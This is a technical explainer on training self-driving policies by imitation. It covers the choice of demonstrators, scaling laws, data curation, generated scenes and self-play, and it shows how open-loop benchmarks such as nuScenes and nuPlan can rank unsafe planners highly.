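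A Belgian road-safety group found that FSD exceeded the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where the group tested it around Brussels (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*). FSD may have copied this habit from human drivers, but there could also be other causes, since the group found that the system often misread the limit (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*).

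Regulators have moved towards a compromise that permits slight speeding. Germany's transport ministry accepts speeds up to 10 percent above the limit, on the grounds that small excesses can sometimes smooth traffic (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). In November, the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's request to reduce the permitted excess in Europe from 50 to 10 percent (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). EU member states may vote on Tesla's system, now renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). A cap limits the harm from copied speeding but does not change what the network learned.

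### Choosing better drivers

A developer can also choose which drivers to copy. For Europe, Tesla used trained operators, who drove 1.95 million miles by hand to produce what it calls "Golden Manual" data. Professional drivers can follow instructions that customers on their way to work would ignore, such as to stop fully at every stop sign.

Learning to Drive (L2D), an open dataset released in stages since 2025, contains driving by instructors and learners. According to Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school*, the company fitted identical sensors to 60 electric cars at driving schools in 30 German cities and recorded for three years. The instructors have at least 10,000 hours of teaching experience, and the learners have 10 to 50 hours of driving. Both groups cover the same places and tasks from the German driving test, which makes it easier to attribute differences in the recordings to the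 driver rather than to the car or the road.

Yaak labels the instructors' driving as optimal, with "zero driving mistakes", and the learners' as suboptimal. The labels are based on who was driving, so they can be wrong when an instructor misjudges a gap or a learner drives well for most of a lesson. Yaak planned to add written explanations of what was wrong with the learners' driving. In one example, a learner steers jerkily to stay out of the path of an oncoming lorry.

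Grading individual events lets a developer remove ten bad seconds from a driving lesson and keep the rest. Instructors who use Yaak's app mark mistakes and near misses, such as driving too close to another vehicle, as they happen, and software learns to flag similar events. The grades still depend on what the instructor notices and on what German driving schools teach.

When data comes from thousands of ordinary drivers, no one rides along to grade them. Crashes are too rare to use for ranking individual drivers, so driver scores are usually based on events such as hard braking, fast cornering and speeding instead. Wang and colleagues suggested rating drivers by physiological signals, but these are not available at this scale.

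Filtering drives by a substitute measure of driving quality, such as hard braking, can remove useful examples. Suppose 200 of 10,000 drives contain hard braking, 150 because the driver was not paying attention and 50 because someone else pulled out. Dropping all 200 would remove the inattentive drivers' mistakes and leave a dataset that looks excellent, but a policy trained on it would have no example of an emergency stop. A score based on braking can also reflect the route, since driving in a city centre requires more frequent braking than driving on a motorway.

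*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) found a similar problem in robot tasks. The length of a robot's path was a poor measure of quality because it depended on where the object and the goal were. The researchers used a different automatic measure to discard the worse half of the demonstrations. Policies trained on the rest did better than those trained on the full mixture, and almost as well as those trained on demonstrations selected by their true quality ratings. But a robot that repeats one task is easier to grade than a driver, because every attempt has the same purpose.

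Choosing whom to copy is harder still when the drivers are strangers. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) trains a policy on the ego vehicle's own path and the paths of surrounding cars recorded by its sensors. This improved results on nuPlan, but the paper notes that some of those drivers may be unsafe and suggests classifying them in future work. Simple rules can catch a few cases. *AXE*, for example, filters one dataset by discarding clips in which the recorded car leaves the mapped drivable area. This removes careless drivers and mapping errors, but it could also remove a driver who moved onto the verge to avoid a collision.

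Selecting only good drivers makes examples of recovery even scarcer. A learner who swerves away from a lorry steers poorly, but the recording includes a situation that an instructor would seldom get into. With a DAgger-style correction, the instructor would show how to steer in that situation, supplying the missing example without the learner's jerky steering.

Choosing drivers also means choosing where and when they drive. Yaak's *A novel test for autonomy* explains that driving instructors record on the routes where they normally give lessons, and repeat them to cover different seasons and times of day. These routes suit the driving test because they have many roundabouts and priority junctions, but they may include few of the places that instructors avoid with beginners.

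## More data against better-chosen data

A developer who wants a safer policy can record more driving of the same kind or change the mix of recordings the policy learns from. Companies have tested the first option with up to 447,000 hours of driving. As the data grew, the policies planned paths closer to those of human drivers. But several studies found that the gains from more data slowed or stopped when the policies drove for themselves.

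### What ten times more driving buys

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the amount of data, the size of the network or the computing used to train it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured one with the carmaker Li Auto. They collected about 4 million demonstrations, or 30,000 hours of driving, which makes the average demonstration 27 seconds long. They trained the same network on six amounts of data, from 10,000 demonstrations to all 4 million, and continued each time until the network stopped improving. On 1,300 recorded test drives, the average displacement error followed

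$$Y = 0.6833\,X^{-0.188}$$

where $X$ is the number of demonstrations and $Y$ the error on a normalised scale. Ten times more data multiplies the error by $10^{-0.188} \approx 0.65$, a reduction of 35 percent. Doubling the data saves 12 percent. Halving the error takes $2^{1/0.188} \approx 40$ times the data, so from 30,000 hours a developer would have to go to 1.2 million.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did a similar study at NVIDIA with 16 to 8,192 hours from more than ten countries. Their formula has a floor, a level below which the error cannot fall however much data the network gets:

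$$y = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

Here $x$ is the number of hours of data and $y$ is the error at the end of a three-second path, as a share of the error after 16 hours of data. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.581. Ten times more data would reduce the error by 4 percent, and unlimited data would reduce it by less than 7 percent. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent improvement would need about 4,000 more hours, a 3 percent improvement 29,000 and a 5 percent improvement 273,000.

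Savings of 35 percent and 4 percent differ too much for either to serve as a general rule. Part of the difference comes from the networks. Naumann and colleagues' main model had one front camera and a small image network. With an image network twice the size, it needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the small one's result with 8,192. Zheng and colleagues' network received seven camera views, lidar, the route and the state of the traffic lights, and their formula has no floor, so it may overstate the gains beyond 4 million demonstrations. Forecasts can be too optimistic even for a single network. The NVIDIA formula, fitted to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

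The error also varied by manoeuvre, which the average does not show. In the NVIDIA data, 91.8 percent of the driving was lane-keeping, 5.2 percent turns and 3 percent lane changes. With all 8,192 hours, the error at the end of the path was 0.88 metres for lane-keeping, 1.73 for turns and 1.54 for lane changes.

The largest study, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used 447,000 hours driven by the company's safety drivers and excluded all automated driving. Its model receives the positions of road users and a map instead of images, and predicts the next 11 seconds for the ego vehicle and the traffic around it. The model's error fell as a power of the compute used for training. The best use of extra compute was to enlarge the network 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. Even so, the best network for a given amount of compute was about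 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more compute for additional examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need so many examples because some kinds of driving are uncommon. If so, a developer could also meet the need by sampling those kinds more often.

### Where closed-loop gains level off

All three studies also had their policies drive in simulation. Zheng and colleagues used 100 scenes reconstructed from recordings. Scores for route following and efficiency rose steadily with more data. Safety and comfort scores improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly, which they attribute to weaknesses of imitation such as causal confusion. Safety and efficiency each make up 25 percent of their total score, so a ten-point gain in efficiency would offset a ten-point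 loss in safety. The closed-loop scenes also differed from the open-loop ones, which may account for some of the disagreement between the two tests.

Naumann and colleagues measured how far a car drove on two simulated highway routes with little traffic before it left the road. The distance grew until the training data reached 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre even with 32 times as much data. Varying the training images and enlarging the planning part of the network did not help. The researchers partly blame covariate shift and recommend adding recovery examples, as DAgger does. A network trained on real images may also do worse on simulated ones, and more real driving data would not fix that.

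Two later studies found similar limits for cloned policies. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained policies on growing numbers of recorded scenes and tested them in a simulator on unseen scenes. The cloned policies' performance levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) trained two kinds of planner on five datasets, each about twice the size of the one before, and tested them on Bench2Drive. A planner that outputs a single best estimate improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. A diffusion planner, which turns random noise step by step into one of the paths a driver might take, kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset.

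| Study | Training data | Closed-loop test | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations | 100 reconstructed scenes | Safety gains slow between 200,000 and 700,000 |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | Two simulated highway routes | No gain after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Up to 447,000 hours | Simulation | Improves as data, network and computing grow |
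| *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* | Growing sets of recorded scenes | Simulation | Cloned policy levels off after about 20,000 scenes |
| Holtz and colleagues | Five sets of CARLA scenes | 220 short CARLA routes | Single-estimate planner slows after about 8,000 scenes; diffusion planner does not |

Zheng and colleagues and Naumann and colleagues found that open-loop error kept falling after some closed-loop gains had slowed or stopped. Baniodeh and colleagues, by contrast, report that closed-loop results improved as training error fell. But they increased network size and compute along with the data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. In Codevilla and colleagues' NoCrash tests, more data sometimes made the driving worse.

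Holtz and colleagues' result may explain why some policies stop improving. When drivers chose differently, a single-estimate planner averages their choices however many recordings it is trained on, whereas a diffusion planner can pick one. Their extra data also differed from ordinary recordings, because they generated 8,000 additional short routes, each built around one scenario, and sampled them evenly from all the routes their program could plan. In the NVIDIA data, by contrast, most of each additional hour was lane-keeping.

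With the extra routes, the diffusion planner's success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 55.3 to 72.7 percent. It also learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which it had failed to do with less data even though it had cameras on all sides. It still ran red lights in 19 percent of its failed drives. In one scenario it ran the light after pedestrians had finished crossing, and Holtz and colleagues suspect causal confusion.

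Changing the network helped about as much as adding routes. Holtz and colleagues compressed the overhead view that the single-estimate planner received, which raised its success rate from 36.4 to 57.4 percent on the same data. Its open-loop error hardly changed, falling from 1.45 to 1.43 metres.

### A few thousand examples of the right kind

Zheng and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the mix of data while keeping the total amount the same. They sorted 2 million demonstrations into 23 types of scenario and picked two on which the policy did badly. Judging by their labels, one involves changing lanes to leave for a side road and the other joining a main road from a side road. The researchers then raised the number of demonstrations of each of these two types in two steps.

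| Scenario type | Demonstrations | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change for a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

Zheng and colleagues say the two steps doubled and quadrupled the data, and report reductions of 9.7 to 16.9 percent and 22.8 to 32.9 percent, respectively. The first step actually multiplied the demonstrations by 1.5 for one type and 2.3 for the other. The second brought them to about four times the original number. The 22.8 percent looks like a mistake, since a fall from 0.786 to 0.593 is 24.6 percent.

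These are large gains for little driving. The 1,926 extra demonstrations of joining a main road amount to about 14 hours at the average length. Under the general formula, cutting the lane-change error by 33 percent would have taken eight times the whole dataset, or more than 14 million extra demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues needed 16,864. Because they chose the two types for their high error, some of the first improvement could be chance, but the error fell again at the second step. They give no results for the types whose demonstrations they removed to make room. Performance on those types probably suffered little, since the exchange involved less than 1 percent of the data. All of these errors are open-loop, so the experiment does not show that the policy joined main roads more safely.

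More data did help with situations the policy had never seen. Zheng and colleagues removed two types of situation from training, passing an obstacle on a highway and queuing to turn, and tested the policy on them. With 50,000 demonstrations, its error was larger in these situations than in similar ones it had seen, but with 2 million, most of that gap had closed. They conclude that the policy had separately learned to drive fast and to pass obstacles at low speed, and had combined the two. A developer who cannot find examples of a rare combination may therefore still gain from more examples of its parts.

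### From a score to a training sample

In data curation, a program describes each frame or scenario, scores it, and draws high-scoring examples more often during training. Some developers then test the policy and search the logs again for situations like those in which it failed.

The simplest score is rarity. *FlowDrive* (2025) gives each nuPlan scenario type the weight

$$w_s = \frac{1}{f_s + \varepsilon}$$

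where $f_s$ is the type's share of the data and $\varepsilon$ a small constant. In a million samples, about 350,000 show a simple stationary car and perhaps one shows a lane change behind another vehicle. Without $\varepsilon$, training would use that one lane change as often as all the stationary samples together, and the network could simply memorise it. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.01, the lane change would have 36 times the weight of a stationary sample instead of 350,000 times. *FlowDrive* also groups samples by the shape of the path and weights the groups in the same way, which does not depend on anyone having named the manoeuvre.

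A developer can also discard common material. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes the data for a program that generates driving scenes. In the raw fleet recordings, 82.8 percent of clips carried the tag "straight road". The developers kept every clip with a rare tag, such as a tunnel, an animal or hard braking, and reduced the whole pool to 497,773 clips, 26.7 percent of its original size. The share of unprotected left turns rose from 4.6 to 17.1 percent and that of rain from 3.7 to 13.9 percent. The selection added no new clips of either kind, so a network is trained on the same left turns more often. Selecting rare clips does not guarantee quality either, since an audit of a sample found invalid frames in the middle of 63 percent of clips.

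A policy's failures can also guide the choice of data. *AXE* chose 1,400 clips from 10,000 labelled ones in NVIDIA's dataset. It first looked for manoeuvres missing from its own data, such as lane changes. After training a first policy, it added clips that resembled the policy's failures, including turns and fast straight driving. A model that reads images and text described each scene, so the search could also find similarities that the tags didn't cover. For Waymo's end-to-end dataset, Xu and colleagues combined such models with hand-written rules and sorted rare events into eleven categories, including construction zones, cars cutting in and objects on the road.

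Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, connect curation to scaling laws. They divide a pool of clips into clusters, for example by city, and use small training runs to estimate how much the policy's score improves after $n$ clips from cluster $i$:

$$\Delta U_i(n) \approx a_i\left(1 - e^{-n/\tau_i}\right)$$

The cluster can add at most $a_i$, and the smaller $\tau_i$ is, the faster its gains shrink. The program then adds one clip at a time from whichever cluster has the largest predicted gain. Suppose one city has $a = 2$ and $\tau = 500$, and another has $a = 5$ and $\tau = 4{,}000$. The first clip from the first city adds about 2/500 = 0.004 points, against 5/4,000 = 0.00125 for the second. After about 580 clips from the first city, the next clip from either city would add about the same amount, and the program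 starts to draw from both.

With this method, Dimlioglu and colleagues used 42 percent fewer clips and matched the result of training on all the data. They measured this by NAVSIM score on short plans, not in closed-loop driving. The method also assumes that the gains from different clusters add up, which ignores any benefit from combining them. Within a cluster, it first takes the clips on which the current policy scores best, whereas *AXE* searches for failures. Developers evidently do not yet agree on which examples are most useful.

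#### Three scores compared in closed-loop driving

Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, compared three kinds of score with the data, network and training method held constant. The policies learned by offline reinforcement learning from more than 100,000 scenarios in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and then drove in simulation. The scores worked as follows:

- The hand-written risk rules gave high scores to sudden changes in acceleration or turning, converging paths, closeness to the road edge, distance from the lane centre and dense traffic.
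- For model uncertainty, Guillen-Perez trained five simple cloned policies, each on a different 80 percent of the data. A moment scored highly if their proposed actions varied widely.
- For rarity, he counted how often drivers chose each combination of acceleration and turning. Unusual actions, such as emergency braking, scored highly.

He used each score in two ways. One method sampled single moments in proportion to their scores. The other sampled whole scenarios, so that the policy was also trained on what led up to the critical moment.

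| Score | Drawn by | Collisions | Left the road | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.0% | 29.5% | 63.5% |
| None, with an imitation term | – | 14.0% | 24.0% | 64.5% |
| Risk rules | Moment | 8.0% | 20.5% | 74.5% |
| Risk rules | Scenario | 11.5% | 25.5% | 72.0% |
| Model uncertainty | Moment | 5.5% | 15.0% | 81.0% |
| Model uncertainty | Scenario | 8.5% | 22.0% | 75.0% |
| Action rarity | Moment | 6.5% | 16.5% | 79.5% |
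| Action rarity | Scenario | 9.0% | 17.0% | 78.5% |

Choosing data by any of the scores reduced collisions, and drawing single moments reduced them more than drawing whole scenarios. Red-light violations fell from 13.5 percent or more to between 2.5 and 5 percent. The second row is probably the fairer baseline, because Guillen-Perez describes the imitation term as part of every policy's training. Compared with that baseline, applying risk rules to whole scenarios made the car leave the road slightly more often.

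The order of the best scores is less certain. Guillen-Perez gives the number of test scenarios as 1,000, but every rate in the table is a multiple of half a percentage point, which would fit 200 scenarios better. With 200, 5.5 and 6.5 percent would be 11 and 13 collisions. Even with 1,000 scenarios, a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between 14 and 5.5 percent, although the table does not show how much the results vary between training runs.

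Like Wen and colleagues' weighting of unexpected actions, these scores can favour defects in the recordings, such as false jolts. For example, if a red light is missing from the data, cars that stop at it would make the simple policies disagree.

In behaviour cloning, weighting examples by the driver's action also changes how often the policy takes that action. Suppose that in 100 nearly identical scenes, 2 drivers braked hard and 98 held their speed. If each case of hard braking counts 20 times as much, the policy learns from the equivalent of 40 examples of braking and 98 of holding speed. A policy that reproduces these proportions would brake hard in 29 percent of such scenes instead of 2 percent. Giving all 100 scenes the same extra weight would not change the proportions. Offline reinforcement learning should be less affected, because it compares actions by their estimated reward. Zimmerlin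 and colleagues' filter also favoured moments when the demonstrator's action changed, and it removed half the frames without a clear loss.

### Generated scenes and their biases

If the logs contain too few turns, a developer can generate more. *FPD-Drive* (2026), from the carmaker NIO and two universities, started with about 240,000 scenes, of which 106,000 came from real recordings and 134,000 from Tian and colleagues' SimScale simulations. For a larger version of the model, the developers added 158,800 generated scenes, almost all of them turns:

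| Route command | Share of original scenes | Generated scenes | Share after adding them | Generated part of each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 25.4% | 60,600 | 30.5% | 50% |
| Right | 11.5% | 96,400 | 31.1% | 78% |
| Straight | 63.2% | 1,800 | 38.5% | 1% |

To make a scene, the developers specify the road map, the camera positions and a box for each object, and describe the scene in words. A video generator turns this into camera images, and another model checks the images before the scene enters the training data. Because the developers set each object's position, a program can calculate whether a planned path would hit one.

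The allocation makes left and right turns almost equally common and splits the combined data into nearly equal thirds by speed: 2 to 5 m/s, 5 to 10 m/s and everything else. Neither balance reflects how often people turn or how fast they drive. This may be useful for learning, but it replaces the bias of the recordings with a mix the developers chose.

The last column of the table shows a possible source of causal confusion. If generated video has a recognisable flaw, such as slightly blurred lane markings, it would appear in 78 percent of right turns and 1 percent of straight drives. A network could learn to associate blur with turning. *FPD-Drive* also receives a route command, which makes this shortcut less useful, but its developers report no test for the shortcut.

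Errors can also arise when the video does not match the specified layout. If the generator fails to draw a cyclist who is in the layout, the calculated labels penalise the policy for hitting someone the video does not show. The layout also determines how the traffic behaves, so no driver will run a red light unless the developer specifies it. If the generator's own training data contained few roundabouts, as fleet recordings usually do, roundabouts are likely to be its least realistic scenes.

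With the generated scenes, the score rose from 94.9 to 95.5 on NAVSIM's broad test set and from 55.9 to 58.1 on its harder one. The developers did not compare the generated turns with an equal number of generated straight drives, so the gain could come from the larger volume, the new mix or both. Their closed-loop tests covered only the version trained without generated scenes.

### Self-play instead of human demonstrations

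Self-play, the method behind *TerraZero*, trains a policy without a human demonstrator. Copies of the policy drive among each other in a simulator and learn from a reward. As the copies improve, the traffic around each one changes, and they face dangerous situations that rarely appear in human logs. Gathering more experience then requires more computing time instead of more recording time.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, applied this to policies that work from images. They trained them in three stages:

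1. A small teacher policy, which received the exact positions of everything nearby, learned by self-play for 25 billion steps.
2. A larger student policy then drove all the cars in a simplified world of plain boxes, lane strips and coloured spheres for traffic lights. At each position that the student reached, the teacher drove on in a copy of the simulation and so produced a path for the student to learn. This is DAgger with every car as a learner.
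3. The researchers adapted the image-processing part of the student to real camera images and left the planning part as it was.

On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from reconstructed real scenes, the self-play policy scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. The difference was larger for a simpler version that outputs only one path, 33.2 against 20.7. In Rowe and colleagues' own simulator, a cloned policy stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while the self-play policy kept improving.

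The advantage reversed in HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash. The policy trained on human driving scored 32.5 there, and the self-play policy scored 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that the human-trained policy tended to drive fast enough to outrun the attackers, while the self-play policy gave way and often got stuck. But across all the scenes, the human-trained policy's average speed at collision was 5.27 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for the self-play policy. At equal mass, the higher speed means about seven times the kinetic energy.

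*DriveZero* (2026) reports a policy trained by reinforcement learning, without copying human actions, that averaged 93.0 across six closed-loop nuPlan tests. It outscored a replay of the recorded human drive in all six, though the comparison favors the policy in tests where other cars react, because a replay cannot respond to them. The training worlds still came from human recordings. Rowe and colleagues likewise took 335,000 starting scenes from nuPlan, so their self-play includes only road layouts found in nuPlan's four cities.

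#### What the reward and the simulator bring in

The reward determines how much risk the policy takes. Suppose a car can enter a gap now or wait for a safer one, and the policy loses 0.05 points for waiting and 10 for a collision. It earns more by going whenever the probability of a collision is below 0.05/10, or 0.5 percent. If the designer sets the collision penalty at 1 point, the limit becomes 5 percent. Each policy would be optimal under its own reward, and the developer could use recordings of human drivers to judge which limit was reasonable only by comparing the policies with them.

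Copies of one policy also respond to each other in predictable ways. On a narrow street they might settle on a habit, such as the uphill car always waiting, that works among copies but fails with a human driver who expects the opposite. To make the traffic more varied, Rowe and colleagues gave each simulated car random reward weights, so that some drove cautiously and others aggressively. This widens the range of behaviour but does not make it human, because a local custom such as Pittsburgh's, of letting the first left-turning car go, would emerge only by accident.

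In Rowe and colleagues' simulator, pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements. A pedestrian does not step back when the simulated car comes too close or hesitate when it fails to slow, so the policy can learn to avoid people but not how they respond to it. The simulator's box world also leaves out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting. The teacher also receives information about road users hidden from the student's cameras. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this mismatch by restricting their demonstrator.

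Human recordings can supply some of what self-play lacks. Rowe and colleagues expect the most capable policies to combine the two, either by penalising self-play that strays too far from human driving or by training on human data afterwards. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues used such a penalty when they adapted their Boston policy to Singapore. The penalty makes the policy easier for other drivers to predict, but it also brings back the habits of the drivers in the recordings.

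## Test data that hides unsafe driving

Developers compare datasets and training methods by testing the resulting policies, so a biased test can lead them to choose the more dangerous policy. They usually split one collection of recordings into training and test sets. If the collection has no snow and few turns, both sets have the same gaps, and the test results don't reveal them.

Suppose a test set has 90 clips of straight driving at a steady speed and 10 clips of turns. Policy A ignores the road and continues the car's present motion. Policy B plans from camera images, which makes its estimate of speed less exact. Their path errors are as follows:

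| Test clips | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.3 m | 0.6 m |
| Turning | 3.0 m | 1.2 m |
| Average with 10% turns | 0.57 m | 0.66 m |
| Average with 30% turns | 1.11 m | 0.78 m |

Policy A has the lower average when fewer than one clip in seven is a turn, even though it would leave the road at the first bend. A larger test set with the same proportion of turns would give the same wrong ranking with more statistical confidence.

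### Planning without cameras on nuScenes

In 2023, many researchers ranked end-to-end policies by open-loop results on nuScenes. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a policy needed to observe the road to score well. Their policy, AD-MLP, was a small network without camera or lidar input. It planned the next three seconds of driving from the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

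AD-MLP had an average error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 1.03 metres for UniAD, two well-known policies that use cameras. Its planned paths hit something in 0.19 percent of cases and VAD's did in 0.14 percent, a difference of only two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The command helped AD-MLP somewhat, because it came from the recording itself. "Turn left" meant that the car went on to move more than two metres to the left within three seconds. Without the command, AD-MLP's error was 0.35 metres.

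The collision measure was also crude. It placed the scene on a grid of half-metre squares, where about 2 percent of the recorded human paths overlapped an obstacle that the car had not hit. Zhai and colleagues called their policy an "impractical toy" and presented its result as evidence against the test.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, looked for the reasons and found that 73.9 percent of nuScenes is straight driving and that turns make up only 13 percent of the test scenes. They also removed the past positions from AD-MLP's input, because a human driver had produced them, and called the result Ego-MLP. They scored all the policies with one program, so their figures are not directly comparable with Zhai and colleagues'. They also introduced a measure of how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road.

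| Policy | Path error | Collisions | Crossed road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, with the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD, with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, trained without the car's own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

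Replacing every camera image with a blank one raised VAD's path error by only nine centimetres. Halving the speed value given to VAD, with the images intact, raised the error to 3.19 metres. VAD had therefore learned to rely mainly on the car's own motion, the same kind of cue that causes some policies to stay stopped at green lights.

The road-edge measure distinguishes Ego-MLP from the better camera-based policies, but it can also give good scores to policies that barely move the car, because very short paths seldom reach the road edge. When Li and colleagues gave VAD input indicating that the car was stationary, its paths crossed the edge in only 1.23 percent of cases, the best result of all.

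One of their experiments closely matches the example of policies A and B. They trained a simple camera-based policy with and without the additional task of mapping the road. Adding the task reduced the collision rate in turns from 2.25 to 0.78 percent but raised it on straight roads from 0.40 to 0.91 percent. Most test scenes are straight, so the overall rate rose from 0.59 to 0.89 percent. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have rejected the change that made turns safer.

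AD-MLP had smaller path errors than UniAD and VAD on nuScenes, but it drove far worse than either on the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive. According to Zimmerlin and colleagues, it had a driving score of 18.05 and completed no route without a fault. UniAD scored 45.81 and VAD 42.35.

More varied recordings can make an open-loop test more informative. The recordings behind *DriveE2E* contain more varied driving than nuScenes, and of the five policies tested on them, AD-MLP had both the largest path error and the lowest driving score. Five policies are too few to show that rankings by path error and driving score would agree in general.

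### Conflicting rankings on nuPlan

nuPlan has both open-loop and closed-loop tests, and Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two favoured opposite kinds of planner. Every planner received an exact map and the exact positions of other road users, so poor detection could not affect the results. The scores run from 0 to 100:

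| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, traffic replayed | Closed-loop, traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open is a small network that receives the centre line of the route and the car's own past motion, but nothing about other road users. It had the best open-loop score of all the planners tested. In closed loop, its small errors built up, and in one example the car left the road. IDM (Intelligent Driver Model) is a formula from 2000 that sets the car's acceleration from its speed and the distance to the car ahead. IDM sometimes chose a different lane from the human driver, which can reduce the open-loop score for that scene to zero even if the lane is safe.

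PDM-Closed simulates 15 variants of IDM, with different speeds and positions in the lane, and chooses the one that scores best on safety, progress and comfort. To make PDM-Hybrid, Dauner and colleagues let a network adjust PDM-Closed's path after the first two seconds. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a path, so the car drove exactly as before, but the open-loop score doubled. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which ranked entries by the average of nuPlan's three scores.

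*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan benchmark paper, also found that learned planners did best in open loop and IDM did best in closed loop. It warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because a similar formula controls the simulated traffic. This probably does not explain Dauner and colleagues' result, since IDM scored almost the same when the other cars replayed their recorded movements. Neither kind of traffic is realistic. Replayed cars ignore the ego vehicle and can run into it, while reactive cars keep strictly to the centre of their lanes and are unusually passive.

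Learned policies have since improved, and DriveZero's average in closed-loop nuPlan tests is about the same as PDM-Closed's, though the scenes were not identical. But path error still predicts driving performance poorly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared path errors with driving scores for seven policies. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. With only seven policies, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. UniAD had the smallest error and the second-lowest driving score.

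### Familiar places and chosen failures

Researchers often split recordings by time so that no drive appears in both training and test data, but two drives can still follow the same street. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* found that in Argoverse 2, a dataset widely used for mapping from camera images, about 45 percent of validation samples and 42 percent of test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. The overlap in nuScenes was larger.

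*Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) examines two driving policies whose original training and test data included drives through the same places. Both policies correctly drew parts of the road that none of their cameras could see. They used only the current images, so they must have learned these parts from the training drives, not remembered them from a moment earlier in the test drive. Separating the training and test data by location cut the accuracy of the predicted lane centre lines to about a third of its original value. In one scene, the policies trained on the original split followed the road safely, while those that had never encountered the place turned too far left and scored zero.

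A robotaxi company that operates only on streets it has recorded might reasonably test its policy on those streets. The result would be weak evidence of how the policy would drive in a new city, or on the same streets after road works have moved the lanes. Bench2Drive results are limited in a similar way because, as Zimmerlin and colleagues point out, the policies are tested in towns where they have already trained.

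The choice of test cases can also favour one policy over another. Suppose two equally good policies each fail by chance, and independently, in 100 of 1,000 scenes. If a developer makes a "hard" test from the 100 scenes where the first policy failed, the first policy fails in all of them and the second in about ten, so the second appears ten times as safe. The distortion is smaller for real policies because they tend to fail in the same difficult scenes, but it still affects the two hard subsets that Zheng and colleagues built from their imitation-only model's worst results. Using a third policy, outside the comparison, to choose the scenes would avoid this problem.

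### Short simulated drives

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop tests. The policy receives a real recorded scene and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulated car then follows this path while the other road users replay their recorded movements. The policy cannot change its plan in the meantime. *BLUE* (2026) gives the size of the standard test set as about 12,000 samples. The score for each plan is

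$$S = N \times D \times \frac{5T + 5P + 2C}{12}$$

where $N$ stands for avoiding collisions that the policy causes, $D$ for staying on the drivable area, $T$ for keeping a safe time to collision, $P$ for progress and $C$ for comfort. Each is at most 1. A plan that leaves the road has $D = 0$ and scores nothing, however close it is to the human path. A safe and comfortable plan that makes only half the possible progress scores (5 + 2.5 + 2)/12 = 0.79.

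This score predicts closed-loop results much better than path error does. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores for eight policies. The collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, because the eight policies' scores on it differed so little, ranging from 97.8 to 99.5 percent.

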